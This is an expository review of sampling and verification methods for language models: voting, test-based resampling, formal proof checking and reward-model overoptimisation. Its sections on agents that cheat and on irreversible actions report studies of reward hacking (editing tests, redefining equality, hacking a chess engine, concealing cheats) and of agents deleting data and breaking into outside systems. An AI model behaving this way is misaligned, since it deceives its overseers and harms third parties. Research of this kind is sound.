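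Part of the gain could have come from using better models. To test this, Liu compared panels of different models with repeated samples from one model, keeping the number of voters and their individual accuracy the same. The mixed panels were still 12.5 to 16.7 percentage points more accurate on AIME 2024. The error correlation was 0.68 between samples from one model, 0.52 between models in the same family and 0.47 between models from different families.

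A correlation of 0.47 is still high, and a panel of four with that correlation has an effective number of only 1.7 independent models. The vote can still work because models that fail on the same question may give different wrong answers. It is less reliable when several models give the same wrong answer. If all four models are wrong together on 10% of questions, and each wrong model has a 50% chance of giving a particular shared wrong answer, all four give that answer on 0.1 × 0.5⁴, or about 0.6%, of all questions. If that chance is 90%, the rate is 6.6%. Liu calls this rate the shared-error floor, because a user who sees only the votes cannot tell these cases from correct unanimous ones.

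The measured floor was 0.4% on MATH-500, 3.0% on GPQA and 14.3% on MMLU-Pro, a general-knowledge test with up to ten options per question. Wrong answers coincide more often on multiple-choice questions because there are only a few to choose from, while an open-ended mathematics problem allows many different mistakes. Some GPQA errors arose because all the models followed the same convention, such as giving a quantity in the textbook's usual unit. Agreement across models is therefore most useful when the answers are open-ended and the models are about equally accurate. Liu notes that the panel doesn't beat a model that is much stronger than the rest, although a user without labelled data may not know which model that is.

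### Reading agreement as confidence

A unanimous vote can still be wrong, though people often treat it as close to certain. In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) drew eight answers from Qwen3-8B to each of a range of medical multiple-choice questions. On MedQA, a set of exam-style questions, all eight answers agreed on 746 questions (59%), and 100 of those unanimous answers were wrong.

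| Benchmark | Unanimous answers that were wrong |
|---|---|
| MedQA | 13.4% |
| MMLU-Pro, medical questions | 17.7% |
| MedMCQA | 22.3% |
| MedXpertQA, expert-level questions | 79.0% |

These votes came from one small model, so they are much less independent than separate opinions from eight doctors would be. A larger model can have the same problem. Althoubi cites an audit by Kaihua Ding in which GPT-4.1 was wrong on 48% of the GPQA questions where more than 80% of its samples agreed. The exact rate is uncertain because the audit did not record which version of the model each run used.

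A vote count alone does not show how likely the winning answer is to be correct. If all eight samples choose option B, the count is the same whether B is right or wrong. Turning agreement into a probability requires measuring how often answers with that much agreement were correct on questions that have known answers and resemble those the system will face. Liu's four-model panel was right on 99.5% of its unanimous answers on MATH-500 but only 76.9% on GPQA, so a rate measured on MATH-500 would be far too high for GPQA.

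Even two medical benchmarks can differ too much for one rule to work on both. Wang and colleagues used labelled questions to set a rule for when the system should answer and when it should refer the question to a clinician. They also gave the model retrieved evidence against its unanimous answer. The model changed 14% to 27% of its wrong answers and 3% to 6% of its correct ones, so these changes helped separate wrong answers from correct ones when the votes could not. With labels from MedQA alone and a 15% limit on the error rate, the system could answer 55% of the unanimous MedQA questions, and 9% of those answers were wrong. When they pooled the labels from MedQA and the medical part of MMLU-Pro, no rule met any of the limits they tried.

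The labelled questions also have to be separate from any used to tune the vote. Li and Long repeatedly used 150 labelled GSM8K problems to pick the best of 25 set-ups for GPT-4.1 mini, then calculated a 95% upper limit on that set-up's error rate from the same problems. The limit was too low in 22.5% of trials, rather than the intended 5%. With fresh labels, it would take about 300 unanimous answers, all correct, to show with 95% confidence that unanimous answers are wrong less than 1% of the time.

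## Pass/fail checks and the wrong answers that pass them

A majority vote picks the answer that the model gives most often. A pass/fail check, such as a suite of software tests, evaluates each answer separately, so it can find a correct answer that appears once in a thousand samples. But it can also pass wrong answers, and when correct answers are rare, even a low rate of such errors can mean that most of the answers that pass are wrong.

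### Why more samples cannot raise the ceiling

Suppose each sample is correct with probability p, and the check accepts a fraction t of correct answers and a fraction f of wrong ones. If the software resamples until an answer passes, Bayes' rule gives the chance that the answer it returns is correct:

p × t / (p × t + (1 − p) × f).

The formula does not include the number of samples, so it gives a ceiling on accuracy at any budget. For a check that accepts every correct answer and 5% of wrong ones, the ceiling depends on p as follows.

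| Chance that one sample is correct | Share of passing answers that are correct | Average draws until a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 90% | 3.0 |
| 10% | 69% | 6.9 |
| 2% | 29% | 14.5 |
| 0.1% | 2% | 19.6 |

When p is 2%, at least one answer passes within ten draws about half the time and within a hundred draws almost always, but in both cases only 29% of the answers that pass are correct. A hundred samples would contain a correct answer 87% of the time, but the loop usually stops at a wrong answer that passes before it reaches a correct one.

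A pass multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by t/f, which is 20 here. Raising a model's accuracy from 2% to 90% requires multiplying those odds by 441, so the tests could pass only about one in 440 wrong answers. Running the same tests again would not help, because the same wrong programs would pass. Adding a second set of tests that also misses 5% of wrong answers, but independently of the first, would raise the maximum accuracy to 89%.

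Rejecting correct answers also lowers the ceiling when f is above zero. If the check in the table accepted only half of the correct answers, the ceiling for the 30% model would fall from 90% to 81%, because the loop would draw more answers and wrong ones would have more chances to pass. If f were zero, the same fault would only double the number of draws.

### Weak models and thin test suites

Stroebl and colleagues (ICLR 2026) measured this ceiling on two sets of short Python problems, HumanEval and MBPP. They used the original tests as the checker and treated a program as correct if it also passed the tests in HumanEval+ and MBPP+, extended versions that add many more tests to each problem. They had at least 200 samples per problem from each model on HumanEval+, with 1,000 for one weak model whose programs rarely passed, and 50 per problem on MBPP+.

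One HumanEval problem is to write a function that returns the positive numbers in a list. The model CodeGen-6B wrote a program that also rounded each number down to an integer. The program passed because the original tests contained only integers. Other faulty programs passed even though they mishandled an empty list, dropped duplicates while sorting, or ran too slowly on large inputs.

The weaker the model, the larger the share of its programs passing the original tests that failed the extended ones, and this relationship was nearly linear across several model families. For many of the weaker models, the ceiling on accuracy from resampling was below the accuracy of a single sample from GPT-4o, the strongest model in the comparison, so no amount of resampling against the original tests would have let them catch up.

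Stroebl and colleagues speculate that weaker models understand the problems less well and therefore write more fragile programs. Some of the pattern follows from Bayes' rule without that explanation, since a lower p lowers the ceiling even if f is the same for every model. The pattern also depends on poor tests. It was stronger when Stroebl and colleagues considered only problems where less than 90% of passing programs were correct (70 of 150 problems on HumanEval+ and 128 of 321 on MBPP+). The true ceilings may be lower than the measured ones, because the extended tests could also miss errors.

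### How many attempts are worth making

A wrong program that passes its tests may do more damage than no program. To study this, Stroebl and colleagues took 200 samples for each HumanEval problem, shuffled them 1,000 times and recorded the first program to pass within a limit of K attempts. A correct program earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 points, depending on the experiment. If nothing passed, the score was 0. The scoring ignored the amount of computation used, so without a penalty for wrong programs there was no reason to stop trying more samples.

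With a penalty of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models shown, which came from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families. With a high enough penalty, the best limit was zero, so it was better not to use the model.

Samples on any one problem are independent, so a later pass is as trustworthy as an early one if the problem stays the same. But the problems that reach a third or fourth attempt are mostly hard ones. The paper's simplified model of Llama 3.1 8B shows the effect. It treats 58% of problems as easy, with an 87% chance of a correct program per sample, and the rest as hard, with a 13% chance. A quarter of wrong programs pass the tests. Applying Bayes' rule after each rejection gives these values:

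| Attempt | Chance that the problem is easy | Share of passes that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 84% |
| 2 | 17% | 58% |
| 3 | 3% | 42% |

If a wrong program loses as many points as a correct one gains, an attempt is worth making only when more than half of the programs that pass on that attempt are correct, so the software should stop after two attempts. If a wrong program loses twice as many points as a correct one gains, the threshold is two thirds and only the first attempt is worthwhile. If it loses more than about five times as many, even the first attempt loses points on average.

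These limits vary between models. Wrong passes became common much more slowly for Code Llama and Cohere's Command models than for Llama 3.1 70B, so more attempts were worthwhile with those models when the penalty was low. The researchers found no intuitive reason for the difference. They used tests written by people, but in practice a model often has to write the tests as well. Its tests may reject correct programs or miss the same cases that its program misses.

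### Checkers with an adjustable threshold

Many checkers score answers, and a developer chooses the score needed to pass. Raising this threshold usually lowers both f, the share of wrong answers that pass, and t, the share of correct answers that pass. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots t against f for every threshold. In *ROC-n-reroll*, Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove that for a single prompt, p and this curve completely determine the accuracy of both resampling and best-of-n.

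With very many samples, only the strictest thresholds matter. If t and f both shrink to zero as the threshold rises, and their ratio t/f approaches s, then both methods approach the same accuracy:

s × p / (s × p + 1 − p).

The limit is 100% if some threshold accepts a few correct answers and no wrong ones.

At smaller budgets, resampling is at least as accurate as best-of-n for the same average number of samples, provided the ROC curve is concave, which roughly means that a higher score always makes an answer more likely to be correct. Suppose p is 30% and the checker is perfect. Best-of-two is right if either sample is, which happens 51% of the time. Resampling can also average two samples if it accepts every correct answer and a random two sevenths of the wrong ones, which makes it right 60% of the time. It does better because it stops as soon as a correct answer appears, while best-of-two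 always draws a second sample. However, best-of-n uses a fixed number of samples and can generate them all at once.

Results from a few samples are weak evidence of what happens with many. Suppose two checkers, at a lenient threshold, both accept all correct answers and half of the wrong ones. If 30% of answers are correct (p = 30%), each checker gives 46% accuracy, so a trial at that threshold could not distinguish them. Raising the threshold might remove correct and wrong answers in equal proportion on one checker, leaving accuracy at 46%, but remove only wrong answers on the other, bringing accuracy to 100%.

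Dorner and colleagues saw a milder version of this on GSM8K. A small model, Qwen3-1.7B, wrote answers, and either Qwen3-4B or Qwen3-32B scored them. Accuracy was the same with both checkers when there were few samples, but a gap opened as the number grew. Developers therefore need to test a checker at the strictness they intend to use. If the highest scores go to wrong answers, the curve is no longer concave, and best-of-n can get worse with more samples. This is a particular risk with learned scores.

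### Proof checkers

When a model writes a proof in a formal language such as Lean, f can be practically zero, because a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from fixed rules. Resampling then has no ceiling below 100%, and a low p only increases the number of samples needed.

On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, far too many for anyone to read quickly. A day later, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the communities behind Lean and its main mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct.

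Dozens of people compiled the Lean code and obtained the same exported proof, which several independently written checkers then accepted. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that all 175,187 modules compiled and that the main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. Without the axiom check, a file could pass by assuming the result it was supposed to prove.

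Proof checkers are software and can have bugs. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a spike in bugs found in Lean's kernel and other proof checkers in 2026, as AI models became good at finding them. Some users worried that an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of proving a theorem. Breitner had not seen an agent try this unless asked to, but he wrote a new checker, con-leche, with a formal proof that it can't accept a false statement. Con-leche was one of the checkers that accepted the Riemann proof.

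A formal proof check certifies that a formal statement follows from the axioms. People still have to make sure that the statement means what they intend. The Riemann hypothesis is that every zero of the Riemann zeta function lies on one line, apart from the "trivial" zeros at the negative even numbers. A formal version that omitted this exception would be false. A version with contradictory assumptions would have a short, valid proof, but that proof would not establish the hypothesis.

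In this case the statement was already in Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. The Lean and Mathlib communities used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge's theorem was exactly that statement.

Ordinary software rarely has an agreed formal specification. For the HumanEval problem of returning the positive numbers in a list, a developer might require a proof that every number in the output is positive, but a program that always returns an empty list would satisfy this. The developer would also have to require that the output contain every positive number from the input, unchanged and as many times as it appeared. A mistake in the specification can let wrong programs pass even when every proof is valid.

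### Agents that cheat on tests

The program that rounded its numbers passed by accident. An agent that can edit files and run commands has other ways to pass, such as changing a failing test or finding the answer online. Researchers call this reward hacking.

If 10% of an agent's attempts succeed honestly and another 4% pass by cheating, 29% of all passes are cheats. If only 1% succeed honestly and the cheating rate stays the same, 80% of passes are cheats. If the agent cannot do the task honestly, every pass is a cheat, and the chance of getting at least one rises from 4% for a single attempt to 34% over ten attempts and 87% over fifty. This problem is worst on hard tasks, where resampling is most attractive.

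An experiment by Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, came close to this extreme. Models were told to win at chess against an engine they could not beat fairly. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 hacked the game environment in 88% of its runs and never won without hacking.

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) built *ImpossibleBench* to measure this kind of cheating. They altered the tests in existing programming benchmarks to contradict the written instructions, for example by requiring a prime-checking function to classify 7 as not prime, and told agents to follow the instructions if the two conflicted. An agent could pass only by ignoring the instructions or tampering with the tests, so the pass rate measured how often agents cheated.

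OpenAI's GPT-5, a 2025 model, cheated on 76% of tasks when the researchers changed one expected result in each task of SWE-bench, a benchmark based on real software projects. The rate was 2.9% on LiveCodeBench, which has shorter, self-contained problems. Some agents edited the tests despite instructions not to. Others wrote code that recognised the test inputs, or redefined "equals" so that every comparison returned true.

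Cheating rates depended heavily on the prompt and on the models' access to the tests. On the version of LiveCodeBench with two contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loose prompt and 1% under one that told it to stop and explain any faulty test. Under the same strict prompt, o3 cheated 33% of the time. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero but also reduced honest success on the original tasks. Making the tests read-only stopped models from editing them, but models could still write code to fit particular inputs.

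Giving agents feedback and more tries helped them both to succeed and to cheat. Across the models, allowing several submissions raised the pass rate on the original SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%, and the cheating rate on the contradictory ones from 33% to 38%. Letting agents stop and ask for human help worked well for some models. It reduced GPT-5's cheating on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks from 54% to 9%, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

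Another model can monitor for cheating after the fact. In Zhong and colleagues' tests, these monitors caught 86% to 89% of cheats on LiveCodeBench but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench. In the earlier example with 1% honest success and 4% cheating, if a monitor removed 65% of the cheats and no honest work, 58% of the remaining passes would still be cheats.

### Measured rates on ordinary tasks

Models may cheat more often on impossible tasks than on ordinary work, because they cannot succeed honestly. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 solvable security challenges, in which an agent breaks into a simulated system to find a hidden string. Each model tried each challenge once under each of three instructions.

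| Instruction about cheating | Passes | Cheats among them | Honest passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 210 | 78 (37%) | 132 |
| Solve it legitimately | 204 | 30 (15%) | 174 |
| List of banned actions, with automatic failure | 185 | 11 (6%) | 174 |

The middle row leaves out one model whose run was invalid. The 37% needs careful interpretation because the agents had web tools and nobody had told them not to look up solutions. Some of the cheating was unnecessary. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 challenges with no instruction, only 8 of them honestly, but passed 20 honestly when told to solve them legitimately. A cheated pass therefore doesn't show whether the model could have solved the task honestly. Even under the strictest instruction, eight models had at least one cheated pass.

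The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found attempted cheating in every model it examined on similar tasks. In AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, models asked about their cheating described it as wrong in fewer than half of cases, and they often did not mention it in their chain of thought. Asking an agent whether it cheated is therefore a poor substitute for inspecting what it did.

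More recent figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), cheating includes tampering with the scorer, crossing a boundary, and reaching a goal in a way that undermines its purpose. The table below combines figures from Gray Swan's own page, Faisal, and InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

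| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The choice of model clearly matters a lot, but even the lowest cheating rate can add up under repeated sampling. If each attempt had a 0.8% chance of passing by cheating, a hundred attempts at an impossible task would have a 55% chance of producing at least one cheated pass. If the agent also succeeded honestly once in a thousand attempts, 89% of its passes would be cheats. These figures assume that every cheat passes the check and that agents cheat equally often on hard and easy tasks, though they may well cheat more on hard ones.

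They also assume that attempts are independent, but they are not when agents can see each other's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. When agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of those with no earlier submissions to look at cheated, compared with 94% of those who saw a teammate's accepted cheat.

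Most agents copied the cheat even when it was labelled as rejected. The effect also carried over to new problems where agents had no earlier submissions to look at. Among agents that had previously seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had not. A search that shows agents earlier failed attempts to learn from should therefore remove the cheats first.

### Actions that cannot be undone

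A check on the finished work comes too late to prevent actions an agent cannot undo, such as sending an email. Faisal reports that in one of Gray Swan's scenarios, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store of software files deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using.

The risk of irreversible harm depends on the number of attempts made, including rejected ones. If each attempt has a 1% chance of causing such harm, the chance that at least one does is about 10% for ten attempts and 63% for a hundred. Even a perfect check on the final result does not change these probabilities.

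Hard tasks increase the danger because they take more attempts and because agents that cannot succeed may search more widely for a way to pass. AISI accidentally made one security task impossible, and the model wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation system. It did no damage, but AISI says the attempt could have succeeded against a less secure system. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a July 2026 attack, lasting several days, in which OpenAI agents looking for the answers to a security test broke into a real company, Hugging Face.

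Destructive actions also turn up in everyday use. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about agents. An AI classifier labelled 622 of them as involving destructive actions and 121 as causing irreversible or critical harm. Nobody has verified the reports, and they don't show how often agents act destructively, because we don't know how many tasks agents completed safely.

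Checking each action before the agent carries it out can reduce the risk. If this stopped 90% of harmful actions in the example above, the chance of harm over a hundred attempts would fall from 63% to about 10%.

Disposable copies of the environment also help, but *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026), a paper on agents that operate a computer through its screen, notes that restoring a saved virtual machine is slow and takes up storage, while replaying an agent's actions may not lead to the same state. When its checker examines an attempt repeatedly, it therefore reads files and web pages without changing them, so that one check cannot disturb the next. This does not work for the agent doing the task, which usually has to change something.

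Developers can also change the model so that each attempt is less likely to cause harm. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is significantly less likely than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to lose data, make unauthorised transactions or get around controls in realistic workplace tests. Lowering the chance of harm from 1% to 0.1% per attempt would have the same effect as the check that stops 90% of harmful actions. Using both would lower the risk over a hundred attempts to about 1%.

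## Ranking candidates with a learned score

A test suite can't distinguish a good essay from a bad one, so for open-ended tasks developers usually use best-of-n with a reward model trained on people's choices between pairs of responses. As n grows, the winning response comes from higher in the range of scores, so the reward model's mistakes on high-scoring responses become the ones that affect the result. A pass/fail check, by contrast, makes the same mistakes at the same rate however many samples the software draws.

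### Why more samples expose a scorer's worst errors

On average, the winner of a best-of-ten search scores above 91% of the model's responses, and the winner of a best-of-1,000 search scores above 99.9% of them. A reward model's training data contain few responses that score this high, so the reward model can make large errors on them without anyone noticing.

Suppose the quality of a model's ordinary responses is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the reward model scores each one at exactly its quality. One response in a thousand is confident nonsense, worth 0, which the reward model scores at 2. This reward model ranks 99.8% of random pairs correctly. But best-of-n returns nonsense whenever any of the n candidates is nonsense, so

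average true quality = 0.999ⁿ × n/(n + 1).

| n | Chance of returning nonsense | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1% | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 31 | 3% | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 10% | 1.09 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.63 | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 2.00 | 0.00 |

True quality peaks at 31 samples, then falls while the score keeps rising, an effect called overoptimisation. With 1,000 samples, quality is worse than with one, but a developer who watched only the score would see steady improvement.

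Some scoring errors never make quality fall as n grows. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) analyses the case where quality is normally distributed and the score adds independent, normally distributed noise. If the noise and quality have equal variance, half of any increase in score is a real increase in quality at every n, so more samples still help. Quality falls only if the errors are concentrated among high scores, as in the nonsense example.

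### The curve that Gao and colleagues fitted

Measuring true quality at every n would take a huge number of human judgements. Gao and colleagues avoided this by letting a reward model with 6 billion parameters define true quality. They used it to label pairs of responses, trained smaller reward models on those labels, and ran best-of-n with the smaller models. If d is the square root of the KL divergence between the best-of-n policy and the original one, the gain in true quality followed

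R(d) = d × (α − β × d).

α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how soon overoptimisation begins. Quality peaks at d = α/(2β), and the whole gain is gone at d = α/β, where the KL divergence is four times as large. For best-of-n, the divergence is about log n − 1. If quality peaked at a divergence of 4, which is about 147 samples, the gain would disappear at about 24 million samples. In the nonsense example it disappears by about 700 samples, so the fitted curve describes a much more gradual failure.

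They chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still fit when they tested it up to n = 60,000. Reward models trained on more comparisons led to higher quality and less overoptimisation, but those trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter generator gained less from the search than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

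A slightly different formula fitted reinforcement learning, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula also fits training methods without a separate reward model. Gao and colleagues could not find a simple rule for how α and β depend on the amount of preference data.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply one for the gain itself. With M comparisons in the training data and a KL divergence of at most K, the achievable gain grows roughly as

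√(the smaller of log M and K).

The log M arises because no method of using the data can do better than picking the best response the data cover. A set of M comparisons covers at most 2M different responses and carries no information about the rest. If quality is normally distributed, the best of m independent responses lies at most about √(2 log m) standard deviations above the average.

A test of the rule used 1,000 prompts and up to 300,000 comparisons. As in the earlier work, a model stood in for human judgement, here a 70-billion-parameter reward model that defined true quality. The rule explained 97% to 99% of the variation, both for best-of-n and for a smoother way of favouring high scores. The safe amount of search therefore depends on how much data the reward model was trained on. Once K passes roughly log M, further optimisation brings no gain and may do harm. Adding data helps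 slowly, because doubling a gain that is limited by data requires quadrupling log M, for instance by going from a thousand comparisons to a trillion.

### What best-of-n can guarantee

Huang and colleagues, whose lower bound shows how poor coverage limits any search with an imperfect scorer, also explain why best-of-n has a peak. On a quality scale from 0 to 1, and up to a constant factor, they prove that

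regret ≤ C × log(1/ε) / n + √(n × ε²),

once n is at least a constant times C × log(1/ε). As before, C is the coverage coefficient, ε² is the scorer's mean squared error on the model's own responses, and regret is the shortfall from a better policy. The left-hand term shrinks with n because a larger batch is more likely to contain a good response. The other term grows because best-of-n can make a response up to n times as likely. A squared error that averages ε² over ordinary responses can therefore average as much as n × ε² over the responses that win.

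The best choice of n gives a regret of about (C × ε²)^⅓, ignoring the logarithm. For C = 10 and ε = 0.01 that is 0.1, while the lower bound for any algorithm has the form √(C × ε²), which is about 0.03. Better analysis can't close this gap, because Huang and colleagues construct cases with good coverage in which best-of-n has a regret of about ε^⅔ or more, whatever n is, and others in which regret keeps growing with n, like √(n × ε²).

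Tasks with only right and wrong answers are an exception, where best-of-n with a well-chosen n comes close to the best possible result. But n is hard to choose, because the right value depends on the prompt and on errors that nobody has measured.

### The pessimistic algorithm

Huang and colleagues' alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, separates the amount of sampling from the degree of trust in the scorer. A developer sets the caution level β, and the software then does the following:

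1. It draws n responses and scores them.
2. It finds the cutoff λ at which the average of max(score − λ, 0) over those responses equals β.
3. It gives each response a weight of max(score − λ, 0) / β, so anything below the cutoff gets zero.
4. It goes through a fresh batch of n responses, accepts each with probability equal to its weight divided by the largest weight possible, and returns the first one accepted. If it accepts none, it returns one more ordinary sample.

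A response with a weight of 5 is about five times as likely as in plain sampling. The largest possible weight depends on β and the range of scores, and drawing more samples does not raise it. In the nonsense example, β = 0.1 gives a cutoff of about 0.56 and raises nonsense to 1.4% of answers, 14 times its rate in plain sampling. Average quality is 0.84 whether the software draws a thousand samples or a million. That is below the 0.94 of best-of-31 but far above the 0.37 of best-of-1,000.

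The weights maximise the average score minus β times the χ²-divergence, a measure of distance from the original policy based on squared probability ratios. This measure suits the problem because, together with ε², it bounds the scorer's average error under the new policy. The more common KL penalty gives exponential weights, which can concentrate probability on a few overrated responses. With the best β, the algorithm's regret matches the lower bound up to a constant. That β depends on C and ε, which are rarely known, so developers have to tune it on prompts where they can measure quality.

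Huang and colleagues drew 20,000 responses per prompt from small open models. On GSM8K, with the 1.4-billion-parameter reward model OASST, best-of-n's accuracy rose and then fell as n increased, even though the average score kept rising. The pessimistic algorithm's accuracy did not fall. The next table gives the change in GSM8K accuracy relative to a single sample from Phi-3-Mini, one of these models, with margins of about one point.

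| Reward model | Best-of-8,192 | Pessimistic algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| OASST | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| Gemma-RM | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| Llama-RM | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| ArmoRM | +13.1% | +12.4% |

The pessimistic algorithm prevented the damage from the weakest reward model but didn't make that model useful, since the gain of 0.9% is within the margin of error. The two best reward models caused no such damage in the first place. Across GSM8K, MMLU (a multiple-choice test) and MATH, the pessimistic algorithm had the higher average in eight of twelve comparisons, many of them too close to call. Huang and colleagues also gave it an advantage by using the best β for each task while keeping n at 8,192 for best-of-n.

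### Average quality or win rate

In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) dispute the conclusion that best-of-n is inferior. They point out that people who compare responses only say which they prefer, so a numerical "true quality" may not exist. Multiplying every score by ten also changes the squared error but not which response wins. They therefore replace all three measures used by Huang and colleagues.

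| Measure | Huang and colleagues | Sriraman and Block |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Average true quality | Win rate, the chance of beating a fresh sample from the original model |
| Scorer's error | Mean squared difference between score and quality | Rate of wrong rankings on random pairs |
| Distance to the better policy | Average probability ratio, C | Probability the better policy has in excess of M times the model's own |

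If e is the pairwise error and E(M) is the excess probability, the regret of best-of-n in win rate is at most n × e + E(n), up to constants and logarithms. Sriraman and Block show that any algorithm that samples and scores will, in some cases, have a regret of about the smallest value of M × e + E(M) over all M. Best-of-n achieves this with a well-chosen n, so no other method can do much better on win rate in the worst case. The pessimistic algorithm can do far worse on win rate than the best method.

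Both papers find that best-of-n gets worse when n is too large, and that it is close to optimal for right-or-wrong tasks when n is well chosen. Sriraman and Block say that their result does not formally contradict the earlier paper's, though they attribute the earlier result to its assumptions. They also interpret the earlier experiments differently, noting that best-of-n with a tuned n mostly did better than the pessimistic algorithm.

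The remaining disagreement is about whether the size of a difference in quality matters. Suppose nearly all of a model's responses have a quality of 0.5. A policy that always returns 0.51 has a win rate of almost 100%. Another that returns 0.49 in 40% of cases and 1.0 in the other 60% has a win rate of only about 60%, although its average quality is 0.80. Huang and colleagues' hard cases for best-of-n involve rare responses with large errors in their scores, and these hardly affect a win rate. Win rate seems a sensible goal for choosing between two acceptable drafts of an email, but it is a poor one for medical advice because it counts a slightly clumsy answer and a dangerous one as equal losses. A low pairwise error also does not guarantee good average quality.

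Sriraman and Block propose a simpler rule than the pessimistic algorithm to stop the deterioration at large n. The software draws many responses and returns a random one from the top fraction 1/M by score, so no response becomes more than about M times as likely as it was under the original model. With M = 20 in the nonsense example, 2% of the returned answers are nonsense and average quality is 0.96 however many samples the software draws, slightly better than best-of-n at its peak. The developer still has to choose M, and the paper is theoretical, with no tests on language models.

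### Choosing the amount of caution for each prompt

A single level of caution may be too high for some prompts and too low for others. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) uses the scores to adjust it. Its optimistic rule divides each response's score by a constant and weights the response by the exponential of the result, while its cautious rule uses weights that rise linearly with the score. If the constant is 0.1, a response that scores 1 gets 148 times the weight of one that scores 0.5 under the optimistic rule, but less than twice the weight under the cautious one. A parameter α varies the weighting smoothly between the optimistic rule (α = 1) and the cautious rule (α = 2).

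The software sets α by looking at how the top scores are spaced. It scales scores to run from 0 to 1, measures how far each of the top K falls short of 1, and computes

κ = the average of log(shortfall of the next-best score / shortfall of this score),

where the "next-best score" is always number K + 1. It then sets α = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀), with κ₀ a constant. Take K = 2 and κ₀ = 0.1. If the top three scores are 0.98, 0.96 and 0.92, κ is 1.04 and α is 1.91, so the choice is cautious. If they are 0.50, 0.48 and 0.46, κ is 0.06 and α is 1.36. The argument is that when many responses score near the maximum, aggressive ranking distorts the policy a lot for little gain, whereas when high scores are very rare it takes aggressive ranking to pick them out.

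Hsu and colleagues tested this on GSM8K, MMLU and MATH with three small generators, four reward models and up to 1,024 samples. The accuracy of best-of-n typically began to fall as n grew, and the pessimistic algorithm stopped improving early. The adaptive method reached higher accuracy than the pessimistic one and did not decline. It did similarly well on AlpacaFarm, a set of open-ended instructions, although that test used another reward model's scores as the measure of true quality.

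The method needs at least about 50 samples, because the estimate of κ is noisy with fewer. Hsu and colleagues describe the formula for α as a heuristic. A more basic limit is that κ depends only on the scores. If the top-scoring responses to one prompt are excellent and those to another are nonsense with the same scores, both prompts get the same α. The distribution of scores can suggest how much damage a scoring error would do, but detecting the error requires evidence of quality from outside the scores.

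### Scoring unfinished answers

Beam search with a process reward model scores partial solutions after each step, whereas all of the methods above score only complete responses. With eight beams, the model writes 64 possible first steps, the software keeps the eight that score highest, and the model writes eight continuations of each. This repeats until all eight solutions are complete. Some systems replace the process reward model, which judges whether each step is correct, with a value model, which estimates the chance that a partial solution will end in the right answer.

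Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared both kinds of guided search with plain repeated sampling, using two 7-billion-parameter models. They measured coverage among the completed solutions. On GSM8K, search with a process reward model led by more than 20 percentage points when each method completed one solution. It had fallen behind by 16 solutions and trailed by about 5 points at 32. The results on MATH were worse, especially for harder problems. These are the differences in coverage between guided search and repeated sampling with DeepSeekMath 7B, in percentage points:

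| MATH difficulty | Value model, 1 solution | Value model, 32 solutions | Process reward model, 1 solution | Process reward model, 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (easiest) | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 5 (hardest) | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |

Guided search performed worse despite using more computation. Yu and colleagues compared the methods at equal numbers of completed solutions, but guided search generated eight candidates at every step for each solution it completed.

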